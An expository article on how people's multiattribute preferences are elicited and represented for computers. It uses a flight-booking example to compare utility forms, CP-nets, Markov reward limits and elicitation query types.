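# Expressing multiattribute goals to computers: how much to ask and how many options to offer

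## What a goal with several attributes is, and the two ways of asking about it badly

People who want a computer to do something usually want several things that conflict. A traveller would like a flight that is quick, comfortable and punctual, but often no flight on sale is best on all three counts. Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants, by asking questions or offering choices, well enough that a machine or an adviser can choose for them. It comes from decision analysis, a branch of operations research that helps people make hard choices by expressing their aims as numbers. Psychologists, interface designers and AI researchers have since taken up parts of it. They all face the same practical problem, which is that each question takes effort to answer, but the machine has to guess whatever nobody asks about.

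### A flight with four attributes

Computer scientists Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier used a flight with four attributes as a small example in their 2008 survey of elicitation methods in *AI Magazine*. An attribute is one measurable aspect of an outcome that a person cares about. Class and number of connections have three levels each, and duration and delay have five each. An outcome is one combination of levels, so there are 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 possible outcomes. For illustration, the number of connections here runs from zero to two, the duration runs from six to ten hours in one-hour steps, and the delay is zero, half an hour, one hour, two hours or three hours.

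The traveller will rarely get the best level of every attribute, so her choice depends on how much of one she would give up for a gain in another. One such trade-off is how many extra hours in the air she would accept to avoid landing late.

Early AI research treated a goal as a target that the machine either hits or misses, as Brafman and Domshlak explain in their introductory tutorial, *Preference Handling*. This works well for puzzles but badly for shopping, because the shopper does not know what is available. If our traveller demands a nonstop business-class flight that takes six hours and lands on time, she may get no results. If she asks only to arrive today, she may get a ten-hour trip with two connections when a much better one was on sale.

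A full ranking of the 225 outcomes would fix that, since the machine could take the highest-ranked flight on sale. But nobody will supply one, because there are 25,200 pairs to compare, and even the most efficient sorting method can need more than 1,400 comparisons.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Even if she supplied the ranking, it would put a nonstop flight above the same flight with a connection without showing whether the difference is worth 20 dollars or 400 to her. She could rank combinations of flight and fare instead, but with hundreds of possible fares, the list would have tens of thousands of entries.

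Rankings are even less adequate when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one flight always lands an hour late, while another lands on time 80% of the time and three hours late otherwise. Everybody prefers a shorter delay, but the choice of flight depends on how much worse a three-hour delay is than a one-hour delay. A traveller with an appointment ninety minutes after the scheduled landing hardly minds an hour's delay. She might risk a three-hour delay only if the chance of landing on time were at least 90%, so she should take the reliable flight. A traveller whose appointment is half an hour after the scheduled landing might accept a 30% chance, so he should take the unreliable one.

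The same method puts all 225 outcomes on one scale. The best outcome (first class, nonstop, six hours, on time) has utility 1, and the worst (economy, two connections, ten hours, three hours late) has utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance *p* of the best and 1 − *p* of the worst, because the gamble's average utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. The numbers 0 and 1 are a convention, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water in Celsius, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are information about the person that a ranking does not contain.

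A multiattribute utility function is a rule that gives each combination of levels such a number. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, name two properties that make it useful: one outcome gets a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it, and under uncertainty the person should choose the option with the highest average number. The second property follows from axioms about consistent choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated in the 1940s.

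### The additive form

Finding 225 probabilities one at a time would be as hopeless as the ranking. The usual way out is to assume that utility is a sum, with one term for each attribute:

u(x) = k₁v₁(x₁) + … + kₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is the outcome and x₁ to xₙ are its levels on the n attributes. Each v is a scale for a single attribute, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best; the traveller's 0.9 for an hour's delay is a value on such a scale. Each k is a weight that measures how much moving that attribute from worst to best counts against the same move in the others, and the weights add up to 1. The formula assumes, among other things, that how much she minds a delay does not depend on which cabin she sits in.

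Two flights at the same fare show the arithmetic. The weights and values are invented, for the traveller with ninety minutes to spare.

| Attribute | Weight | Flight A | Value of the level | Flight B | Value of the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.1 | economy | 0 | economy | 0 |
| Connections | 0.2 | none | 1 | one | 0.5 |
| Duration | 0.2 | 6 hours | 1 | 8 hours | 0.5 |
| Delay | 0.5 | 2 hours | 0.4 | none | 1 |
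| **Utility** | | | **0.60** | | **0.70** |

She should take flight B, although it is slower and has a connection. The figures show her trade-offs. An extra hour of scheduled flying lowers a flight's value to her by a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05. The first hour of delay lowers it by a tenth of 0.5, which is also 0.05, so she would fly an hour longer to avoid that delay. The second hour of delay, which makes her miss the appointment, lowers it by five times as much. If price were a fifth attribute, the same arithmetic would show how many dollars she would pay to avoid the delay.

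A weight is meaningful only relative to the range its attribute can cover. If the longest possible delay were half an hour, the same traveller should give delay a far smaller weight, because going from the worst delay to the best would matter much less to her. "Punctuality matters more to me than speed" doesn't specify a weight, because it leaves out the ranges.

### Interviews, first with an analyst and then with a program

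Decision analysts got these numbers by interviewing their clients. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the method in their 1976 book, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. It was already in use by then, and Keeney (1975) reviews several cases in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*. For his doctorate, he interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts and built a utility function over two attributes: the share of requested blood that the hospital could not supply, and the share that passed its legal lifetime of 21 days unused. In another study, Yntema and Klem worked with twenty US Air Force pilots on the safety of landings, with cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel as the attributes. They then gave each pilot forty pairs of situations, compared his choices with the ones his utility function implied, and judged the match satisfactory.

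These conditions were favourable, since the pilots knew landings thoroughly and Keeney found the nurse interested and enthusiastic. Even so, he regarded measuring preferences as the weakest part of decision analysis, weaker than defining the problem or estimating the chances. His criteria for a good form of utility function include being general enough for many real problems and needing as few questions as possible. These two criteria conflict, and much of the later literature is about how far one can meet both.

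A query, meaning a single question put to the person, can also be hard in itself. Keeney and Sicherman explain why early queries were harder than they had to be. An analyst needs n equations to find n weights, and gets each equation from a pair of options between which the client is indifferent. Solving the equations by hand was tedious, so analysts chose questions that made most of the terms vanish. In the flight example, an analyst might ask, "If you could take either a ten-hour economy flight with two connections that lands on time, or a gamble between the best flight imaginable and the worst, what chance of getting the best would make you indifferent between them?" The answer is the weight of delay, with no further calculation, but the traveller has to imagine extremes she may never have experienced and weigh changes in all four attributes at once.

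Keeney and Sicherman wrote a program called MUFCAP to do the arithmetic. Because the computer could solve awkward equations, the analyst could ask about ordinary outcomes that differed in only two attributes. The program then produced other combinations that the client ought to find equally good, and the client could object if they did not look equal. To illustrate this, they reworked Keeney's earlier study of where to build an airport for Mexico City, which had six main attributes, from cost to the number of people exposed to heavy noise. Keeney had originally set the weights using gambles over all the attributes at once. They argued that he could have avoided those gambles by using MUFCAP.

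Once the user had named the attributes and their ranges, the program also set default values, making all the weights equal and every single-attribute scale a straight line, so that the user could start evaluating at once and make corrections later. This is convenient for an analyst who makes those corrections, but a hurried traveller who kept the defaults would get the wrong flight for her, flight A, by a score of 0.58 to 0.50.

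Other interactive programs followed, including *MAUD* (Humphreys and Wisudha, 1981), written for the US Army's research institute for the behavioural sciences. The larger change was in who answered the questions. Brafman and Domshlak distinguish complex decisions, made with an analyst's help, from online shopping, where users are reluctant to give much time or information and nobody can train them first. Someone booking a flight will not sit through an interview that a hospital or a ministry would accept.

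### Asking too much

Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, judge a search tool on accuracy and effort. Accuracy is how often users end up with the option they would have picked after looking at all of them. Effort is the time or number of rounds it takes them to get there. They place the Keeney and Raiffa interview at the end of the range where only accuracy matters. For example, it might ask someone looking for a flat whether, all else being equal, 30 square metres an hour from the centre is better than 20 square metres five minutes away. If the person can answer a long series of such questions, the interview produces a precise model of their preferences.

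An interview asks too much when the person gives up before the end, starts answering carelessly, or spends more effort than the better decision is worth. If the questions start with class and our traveller leaves before they reach delay, the machine has no information that separates flight A from flight B. If she is tired by the time delay comes up and gives it a weight of 0.3, with 0.25 each for connections and duration, flight A ranks first and she misses her appointment.

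If she answers every question carefully, most of her effort is wasted. Both flights are in economy, so no question about class can affect the choice between them. Given her values for the individual levels, B is better whenever the weight of delay is above about 0.46, however the remaining weight is divided. One answer that put the weight safely above that threshold would have settled the choice, and every later question would only add to the response burden, which is the time, effort and annoyance of answering. Boutilier (2009) describes the general problem for designers as deciding when elicitation improves the decision enough to be worth the effort.

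### Offering too little

Her booking site might have only three buttons, for the cheapest flight, the fastest and the one with the fewest connections. The fares are equal, and the other two buttons both select flight A. She will never get B, because she can't tell the site that she would accept a longer trip to land on time. Her regret, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of the best one available, is 0.10 on her own utility scale.

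The interface lacks expressiveness, the range of different goals that it lets a person state. Two people with different best flights have to give the site the same input, so whichever flight it returns is wrong for at least one of them. A short menu does harm only when someone has a trade-off that would change the decision and can't state it. For example, if a nonstop, six-hour, punctual economy flight were on sale at the same fare, it would match or beat both A and B on every attribute. Neither A nor B would then be Pareto-optimal, and the three buttons would be enough for anyone choosing among the three flights.

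### Both at once

An interview can be long and still leave the person no way to say what matters. The two failures can therefore occur together, and asking a moderate number of questions won't necessarily prevent both.

Viappiani and colleagues give the example of a student looking for a room in a Swiss town. She wants a low rent, no furniture and a walk of less than ten minutes to the university. Her best choice is an unfurnished studio at 600 francs, five minutes away. The tool first asks whether she would like a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference but has to answer, so she says apartment because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. That answer pushes the search towards an apartment fourteen minutes away at the same rent, or even one at 800 francs. Her answer is what Keeney calls a means objective, something a person asks for because she believes it goes along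 with what she really wants. More questions of this kind would add to her work and lead her further from the studio.

A flight-booking site could make the same mistake by asking forty questions about seats, meals and airlines but none about delays. The traveller with the appointment would name an airline she believes is punctual, and the site would wrongly record her as loyal to that airline.

Even an interview that covers all four attributes thoroughly can miss the attribute that decides the choice. Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, observe that people are often unaware of a preference until an option violates it. For example, a traveller might not think to mention that she dislikes a connecting airport until the machine proposes a flight through it. The flight example has an attribute for the number of connections but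 none for their location, so more questions about its four attributes would not have revealed this preference.

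## Forms in which a goal can be written, and what each leaves out

The additive formula needs few numbers because it assumes that the attributes do not interact. Other formulas assume less and need more numbers, and some ways of writing a goal use no numbers. The designer has to choose a form before asking the first question, and the choice determines how many answers the machine needs and which goals the person can state.

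### Counting the numbers

A computer that assumes nothing about the traveller needs her to supply 223 utilities, one for each of the 225 flights except the best and the worst, which are set to 1 and 0 by convention.

The additive form needs 11 numbers. On each attribute's scale, the values of the worst and best levels are fixed, so only the levels between them need numbers. Class and connections have one such level each, and duration and delay have three each, which makes 8. The four weights add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth, which brings the total to 11.

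The gap widens quickly as attributes are added. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) mentions a case with 25 attributes. Even if each attribute had only two levels, a function with no structure would have 33,554,430 free numbers, while an additive one would have 24.

Suppose our traveller cares more about her seat on a long flight, and minds connections less in first class because she can use the lounge. Duration then interacts with class, and class with connections. Each interaction needs a table of corrections to the additive sum. In the table for duration and class, the corrections can be set to zero for every six-hour flight and every economy seat, because the separate scales for duration and class already cover those cases. The other four durations and two classes leave 4 × 2 = 8 free corrections. The table for class and connections likewise has 2 × 2 = 4.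 Together with the 11 numbers for the additive sum, that makes 23. If all six pairs of attributes could interact, the total would be 63.

### Testing whether a sum is good enough

According to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), the additive form is valid if and only if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that offer the same probabilities for each attribute taken separately.

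An analyst can test whether an additive utility function suits a traveller by asking her to choose between two coin tosses, with connections and delay held constant. The first toss gives her either six hours in first class or ten hours in economy. The second gives her either six hours in economy or ten hours in first class. Both offer an even chance of a short flight and an even chance of first class, so an additive function makes them equally good. A traveller who cannot sleep in economy will probably choose the second toss, because it guarantees her either a short flight or a bed, and an additive function cannot represent that preference.

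Even when there is no risk, a goal can be written as a sum only if someone who prefers one level of an attribute to another does so whatever the levels of the other attributes, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales explain. To test this, we can ask our traveller whether she prefers first class to economy on a six-hour flight, and then ask the same about a ten-hour flight. She says yes both times, so she passes, but she fails the coin-toss test because her preference is stronger on the longer flight.

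### The multiplicative form

A weaker condition, utility independence, allows the strength of a preference to vary in this way. It holds when a person's preferences among gambles on some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others (Abbas 2010, *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*). To test whether delay meets this condition, an analyst might ask a traveler which certain delay is as bad as a 50-50 gamble between no delay and a three-hour delay. The analyst asks this question about a nonstop flight in first class, then about an economy flight with two connections. Delay passes the test if the answer is the same for both.

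If every group of attributes passes, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is:

1 + K u(x) = (1 + K k₁u₁(x₁)) × … × (1 + K kₙuₙ(xₙ))

The u's on the right are the same single-attribute scales as the v's in the additive formula. Each attribute's k is the utility of an outcome with that attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst. K is a single constant for the whole function.

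Testing every group would be laborious, since four attributes form 14 groups, not counting the full set. Keeney's 1974 article *Multiplicative Utility Functions* shows that checking as many assumptions as there are attributes is enough, which here means four. Each assumption involves only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles over one, and Keeney expected decision makers to be able to judge whether it holds.

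The k's do not have to add up to 1. They determine K, because setting every attribute to its best level gives 1 + K = (1 + K k₁) × … × (1 + K kₙ). The flight example therefore has 12 free numbers, 8 for the scales and 4 for the k's, which is only one more than in the additive form.

The meaning of K is easiest to see with two attributes. Multiplying out the formula gives:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K k₁k₂u₁u₂

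Suppose that only class and duration vary. The traveller gives ten hours in first class a utility of 0.4 and six hours in economy a utility of 0.8. These add up to 1.2, but six hours in first class must have a utility of 1, so the last term has to be −0.2, and K is −0.2 / (0.4 × 0.8), or −0.625. First class adds 0.4 to the value of a ten-hour flight but only 0.2 to that of a six-hour flight. A negative K means that the attributes are substitutes, so a good level of one makes a good level of the other less valuable. The coin toss that guarantees her either a short flight or first class has an average utility of 0.6, against 0.5 for the toss that gives her both or neither.

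A positive K means that the attributes are complements. Someone flying to a brief ceremony might miss it if either the flight or the delay is long. He could give a utility of only 0.2 to both a short flight with the longest delay and a long flight that is punctual. The last term is then 0.6 and K is 15. He would choose the toss that gives him both good levels or neither, since one is of little use to him without the other. When K is zero, the last term disappears and the form is additive.

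In an extreme case of complements, the worst level of any one attribute makes the whole outcome the worst possible. Abbas gives the example of a cancer patient who sees any outcome with the minimum level of health or of consumption this way. No additive function with positive weights on both can represent this preference, because it would still assign a higher value when the other attribute improved.

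A single K makes the attributes either all substitutes or all complements, so our traveller could not say both that first class makes up for a long flight and that punctuality is worth more when the flight is short. The multilinear form removes this limit by giving every group of attributes its own constant. It requires only that each attribute be utility independent of the rest. Four attributes need 15 constants, of which 14 are free because they all add up to 1. The 8 numbers for the scales bring the total to 22.

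Even the multilinear form requires each attribute's scale to keep the same shape whatever the values of the other attributes. Abbas warns that, for health and wealth, this would mean a person's attitude to financial gambles never changes with her health. The flight example can also violate this requirement. If all the flights leave at the same time and the appointment is at a fixed hour, a longer flight leaves less time to spare. The traveler might then miss the appointment because of the second hour of delay on a short flight, but because of the first on a long one.

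### Overlapping groups of attributes

Generalized additive independence, or GAI, allows any interaction within chosen groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. For the traveller whose feelings about class depend on duration and whose feelings about connections depend on class, the formula is:

u = u₁(duration, class) + u₂(class, connections) + u₃(delay)

This is the form with 23 free numbers. A utility function has this form exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles whose chances match for each group of attributes, rather than for each attribute as in the additive form. Braziunas and Boutilier credit Peter Fishburn with proving this.

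The formula assumes that duration and connections do not interact within a given class. To test this, an analyst can offer a traveller a choice between two coin tosses, both for business-class flights with the same delay. One toss gives six hours nonstop or ten hours with two connections, and the other gives six hours with two connections or ten hours nonstop. If she prefers one toss to the other, the formula needs a group that contains both duration and connections.

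*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) points out that GAI ranges from an additive function to one with no structure. Putting each attribute in its own group gives the 11 numbers of the sum, and putting all four in one group gives 223. The designer can therefore add numbers only where the person's preferences interact.

Because these tables overlap, an entry in one of them means nothing by itself. Braziunas and Boutilier show this with an example that also works for the flight. Suppose the table for duration and class gives 10 to a six-hour flight in business class and 5 to one in economy. If we subtract 5 from all its business entries, add 5 to all its economy entries, and make the opposite changes in the table for class and connections, every complete flight keeps its utility. But the first table now gives the six-hour flight 5 in business and 10 in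 economy. Both versions describe the same traveller, so asking her for "the value of six hours in business class" cannot determine which numbers the machine should enter.

The remedy is to hold some other attributes fixed. For a given delay, the traveller's utility function satisfies:

u(duration, class, connections) = u(duration, class, nonstop) + u(six hours, class, connections) − u(six hours, class, nonstop)

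Every term on the right is the utility of a complete flight, so it has a definite meaning. The first two terms both include the contribution of class, and the subtraction keeps it from being counted twice. Six hours and nonstop are reference levels, and any others would do.

A question about duration and class must therefore specify the number of connections, as in "Suppose the flight is nonstop. How does eight hours in business class compare with ten hours in first?" In general, a question must fix every attribute that shares a group with one it asks about. This question can leave out delay, which shares a group with neither duration nor class. Braziunas and Boutilier prove that attributes outside those groups cannot affect the answer. The machine still needs a few comparisons of complete outcomes to put the tables on a common scale, but most questions stay short, which matters in a problem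 like the one in their experiments, with 26 attributes.

### Limits and priorities

People often state goals without weights. A hard constraint divides options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a traveller who sets one limit on each attribute gives at most four answers. Separate limits can easily express "I must land by noon", but they can't express "I would take a second connection if it saved me three hours", because each limit applies regardless of the other attributes.

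If the goal also names something to maximize or minimize, the computer can choose among the flights that meet the limits, as in "the shortest flight that lands no more than half an hour late." But this form treats a 29-minute delay as no worse than arriving on time and a 31-minute delay as unacceptable, which suits someone who has to catch the last train but not most other people.

A strict priority order ranks the attributes by importance. The machine compares flights on the first attribute and uses the next one only to break ties. With four attributes, the traveller has just 24 orders to choose from, provided the better levels of each attribute are already specified. She can easily say "punctuality first, and among equally punctual flights the shortest", but she cannot say that she would accept half an hour's delay to avoid four more hours in the air. Under that order, a punctual ten-hour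 economy flight with two connections beats a nonstop six-hour flight in first class that lands half an hour late. If the machine measures delay to the minute, ties will be rare and the other three attributes will hardly ever matter.

When there is no risk, an additive function can rank the 225 flights exactly as a priority order does. If the order is delay, duration, connections, then class, and the levels are equally spaced, weights of about 0.80, 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01 work, because one step on any attribute outweighs all the lower-priority attributes combined. With risk, the two forms can lead to different choices. Someone who gives absolute priority to the lowest average delay would reject a one-in-a-million chance of a half-hour delay even in exchange for a flight four hours shorter. Under any fixed weights, that exchange becomes worthwhile once the chance of delay is small enough.

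### Preferences that depend on circumstances

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a set of rankings of each attribute's levels, which can depend on the levels of other attributes. For each attribute, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, ask the person which other attributes can change her preferences over its levels. They call these other attributes its parents. She then ranks the attribute's levels for each combination of its parents' levels, with everything else equal.

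A traveller can easily say in this form, "If the flight is long, I prefer business class, but if it is short, I would rather sit in economy with my colleagues." Duration is the parent of class, so the traveller ranks the classes separately for each of the five durations. Duration, connections and delay need one ranking each. In total, the traveller gives eight short rankings and no numbers.

These rankings can imply more than she intended. Suppose she prefers shorter flights, and the only options are six-hour and ten-hour flights in economy or business. Six hours in economy beats six hours in business, because she wants to sit with her colleagues. Six hours in business beats ten hours in business, because it is shorter and the cabin is the same. Ten hours in business beats ten hours in economy. So a short flight in the wrong cabin beats a long flight in the right one, although nobody asked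 her to compare them. In an example about soup and wine, Boutilier and colleagues also note that a preference about a parent always takes priority over one about its child.

A CP-net contains no trade-offs between unrelated attributes. Flight A from the earlier table has fewer connections and a shorter duration than flight B, but a longer delay. The traveller has ranked the levels of each attribute without saying how much a step on one is worth against a step on another, so the CP-net cannot determine which flight she prefers. A similar gap can arise when a person finds two values impossible to compare, but here the form gave the traveller no way to compare them. Boutilier and colleagues also deliberately leave out risk.

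Some simple wishes about matching also lead to contradictions. Suppose a traveller does not care whether she lands at the north or the south airport, but wants a hotel near whichever one it is. Declaring herself indifferent between the airports, all else equal, makes them equally good when the hotel is held fixed, whether it is the north hotel or the south one. Combined with her preference for a nearby hotel, this implies that the north airport with the north hotel is better than itself. To avoid the contradiction, she would have to treat each pair of airport and hotel as a single attribute.

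CP-nets work best when every combination is available. The machine goes through the attributes from parents to children and picks the best level of each, which takes time proportional to the number of attributes. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to arrange X-rays, scans and notes on a screen according to a doctor's preferences, and to rearrange them whenever the viewer opens or hides an item. A booking site is harder because it sells only certain flights and has to compare them with each other. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that comparing two outcomes in a CP-net is NP-hard even when the network has no cycles, so no known method is fast in every case.

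### A single reward number

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to maximize the total numerical reward it receives on average. The designer writes the goal as a reward function, which usually depends only on the current state and the action the machine takes. Such a reward is called Markov. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state.

If the machine books a single flight, a reward can express everything that a utility function can. The completed booking contains all four attributes, so the designer can set the reward equal to the traveller's utility, including any interactions between attributes. Rewards are more limited when they accumulate over several steps, or when the goal concerns a policy's average performance on several attributes.

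Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the goal is to use each action in exactly one state. A return trip can have the same structure. Suppose a traveller has one voucher for each of two airlines, North and South, and each voucher is valid for a single flight in either direction. She wants to use both, in either order. The state records only whether the machine is booking the outbound or the return flight. Let the rewards for the outbound flight be a for North and b for South, and for the return flight c for North and d for South.

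| Outbound | Return | Total reward | Uses both vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | a + c | no |
| North | South | a + d | yes |
| South | North | b + c | yes |
| South | South | b + d | no |

Both plans that use the two vouchers should score higher than both plans that waste one. But the scores of the two good plans add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the scores of the two bad plans. Whatever numbers the designer picks, the good plans cannot both score higher than both bad ones. Discounting the second reward, as reinforcement learning usually does, does not help because it only rescales c and d. The difficulty is the same as with additive utility, except that the sum runs over steps instead of attributes.

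The designer could reward just one of the good plans by setting a and d to 1 and b and c to 0. This works until North's outbound flight sells out. The machine then has to fly out with South. Because it gets 1 for returning with South and 0 for returning with North, it returns with South and wastes a voucher.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such goals are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports if none does, but it needs a full description of the environment, which a designer often lacks.

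One reply is to add information to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these results concern rewards that are Markov in the same state space. If the state on the return flight also records which airline the machine used on the way out, the designer can reward the machine for using the other one. The reward function then has six entries instead of four. With ten flights and a record of every earlier choice, it would have 2,046 entries instead of 20. A designer who knows the goal can record only the information it requires, but has to work out which information that is before training starts.

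In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study goals with several separate rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies correctly only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose a machine books a year of trips for a traveller who wants to neglect neither speed nor punctuality, so she judges a policy by the lower of its two average scores. Always taking the fast flight scores 1 for speed and 0 for punctuality, and always taking the punctual one scores 0 and 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them for each trip averages 0.5 on both, so she ranks it highest. Any weighted sum puts the coin toss halfway between the other two policies, so it cannot rank the coin toss above both.

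Strict priorities fail in the same way, and so does maximizing one reward subject to a minimum level of another. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as a minimum that every policy meets.

These results assume that the reward must rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate show that if the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable Markov reward always exists, as long as that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They use the stricter standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters. The sold-out flight example supports their choice, since the reward there put the best plan first but misranked the alternatives.

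Attitudes to risk over the total are also hard to write as a Markov reward. A person might prefer a sure total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Decision analysis represents this preference by applying a curved function to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, with the usual discount rates, no other Markov reward can reproduce such a curve over all possible histories. Such a reward can exist in some environments where the state reveals the whole history, but the designer must then know the environment in detail, and the reward may not work in another one.

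Some goals, such as "Never leave me somewhere I can't get home from tonight", concern what the machine could do rather than what it does. A designer with the full timetable can list the places with no way home and penalize each one, but the list will be wrong when the timetable changes.

The other reply is to keep the rewards separate, as a vector, and add a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for strict priorities and for constraints, and they sketch a method for any rule smooth enough to improve in small steps. This restores what the single number left out, but the person must also supply the rule. Most programs that learn a reward from people's choices don't collect such a rule, because they are built to fit a single Markov reward. When no such reward can express a person's goal, asking more questions won't correct the error.

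## Kinds of question, and what each answer is worth

Once the designer has chosen a form for the goal, the machine has to work out the numbers in it from the person's answers. An answer can give an equation, such as "the weight of delay is 0.5", or only an inequality, such as "the weight of delay is more than 0.48". An equation is more informative, but people find it harder to supply. The examples below use the additive form, and several use the two economy flights introduced earlier. Flight A is nonstop, takes six hours and lands two hours late. Flight B has one connection, takes eight hours and lands on time.

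### Ratings and points

In a direct rating, the traveller rates the importance of each listed attribute from 0 to 100, and the program divides each rating by the total to get the weights. This is quick even for a long list, but she can rate everything as important. Suppose she rates delay at 90, duration and connections at 80 each, and class at 70. Delay then gets a weight of 0.28 instead of 0.5, so the program books flight A. *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (Netzer and Srinivasan, 2011) describes this as a common fault of importance ratings, because the person never has to give up one attribute for another.

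Point allocation forces her to do so, since she has to divide exactly 100 points among the attributes. But she also has to keep track of how many points she has left, and *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) cites evidence that this makes people less consistent when they answer the same question twice. Netzer and Srinivasan add that even a diligent person finds the task difficult with ten or more attributes.

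People can also rate whole options, such as by giving a film four stars. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) avoid asking for ratings, arguing that numbers are an unnatural way to express a preference and that a person's ratings shift with her mood. They consider comparisons easier to make and more stable.

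### Gambles

The standard gamble, which put the flights on a scale from 0 to 1 at the start, gives an exact utility. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain two-hour delay and a gamble with a 40% chance of no delay and a 60% chance of a three-hour delay, the two-hour delay has a utility of 0.4.

The method assumes that she treats probabilities as the theory says she should. Riabacke and colleagues point out that some people dislike gambling in general, and that people often give extra weight to a sure outcome. A traveller like this would demand better odds before giving up the sure two-hour delay. If she demanded 60%, the machine would score flights A and B equally, and if she demanded more, it would choose A.

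A yes/no bound query uses the same gamble, but the machine sets the probability and she only says whether she prefers the gamble or the certain outcome. If she prefers a gamble with a 50% chance of no delay to a certain two-hour delay, the value of that delay to her is below 0.5. The next query can use a 25% chance. If each answer halves the range of possible values, the range is about 0.03 wide after five answers.

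These questions are easy when the probability is far from her point of indifference and hard when it is close, but the machine may need answers to the hard ones to choose the right flight. Flight B is better for her if the weight of delay is above about 0.46. The machine could offer her a choice between the worst flight with its delay removed, for certain, and a gamble with a 48% chance of the best flight and a 52% chance of the worst. If she takes the certain flight, the weight of delay is above 0.48 and the machine should book B. But her true weight is 0.5, so the two options look almost equally good to her and she could easily take the gamble by mistake. A program that assumes every answer is correct would then permanently rule out her true weight.

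### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the person imagines an option with every attribute at its worst level and says which attribute she would most like to move to its best level. That move, or swing, gets 100 points. She then chooses the next most valuable swing, gives it points in proportion to the first, and does the same for the remaining attributes.

Suppose a colleague is flying to the same appointment. He has to fly in economy, so only three attributes can vary. He starts from a ten-hour flight with two connections that lands three hours late. He would most like to remove the delay, so he gives that 100 points. He gives 60 to cutting the flight to six hours and 40 to removing the connections. The points add up to 200, and dividing by the total gives the weights:

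- delay: 100 / 200 = 0.5
- duration: 60 / 200 = 0.3
- connections: 40 / 200 = 0.2

Each number after the first is an equation. The 60 points mean that the weight of duration is 0.6 times the weight of delay.

The question names the worst and best levels, which gives him a chance to take the ranges into account. Suppose the airlines now guarantee that no flight will land more than an hour late. If his scale for delay matches our traveller's, the first hour accounts for only a tenth of the harm of a three-hour delay, so he should cut delay from 100 points to 10 and leave the other two at 60 and 40. If he repeats his old points because he still thinks of punctuality as most important, the machine will treat landing an hour late as worse than four more hours in the air, although by his own trade-offs it is only as bad as forty more minutes.

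Riabacke and colleagues report that in many experiments people adjusted their weights too little when the attributes' ranges changed, even when the question stated the ranges explicitly. As of 2012, the reviewers knew of no method that had solved this problem.

### Choosing between two options

A choice between two complete options is the most familiar query. The traveller sees flights A and B with all their attributes and picks one. With her scales for the single attributes, choosing B means that:

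0.6 × k(delay) > 0.5 × k(connections) + 0.5 × k(duration)

This rules out every set of weights that makes the inequality false, including equal weights. Many other sets remain, so the machine usually needs several choices to find the trade-offs.

Since people make mistakes, many programs treat a choice as evidence rather than proof. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that the person compares two utilities, each with random error added. Another common model makes the probability of choosing the first option e^u₁ / (e^u₁ + e^u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the two utilities on a scale fitted to the answers. With a gap of 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. An answer then makes some weights less likely without ruling them out, so later answers can correct a mistake.

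Complete options with many attributes are hard to compare, so the machine can instead show two options that differ in only two attributes. For example, it might ask the colleague to choose between a ten-hour flight that lands on time and a six-hour flight that lands three hours late, with the same number of connections. If he picks the punctual flight, delay has a larger weight than duration. The machine can then reduce the delay on the short flight until he finds the flights equally good. If that happens at a two-hour delay, the weight of duration is 0.6 times the weight of delay, which agrees with his swing weights.

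This version makes the trade-off explicit, and three such equations are enough for four attributes. Checking that the answers are consistent takes more equations, because four attributes form six pairs and ten form 45. Riabacke and colleagues note that this method tends to give the most important attribute a larger weight than direct rating or swing weighting does, so the same person can get a different flight depending on the kind of query.

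### Ranking

Someone who ranks five flights compares four pairs of neighbours in the list, and these comparisons imply the order of the other six pairs. An easier option is to rank only her top three, or to pick a favourite and sort the rest into good and bad. Like the full ranking of 225 flights, these answers don't show how much she prefers one flight to another, but a ranking of well-chosen flights can narrow down the weights she gives to each attribute.

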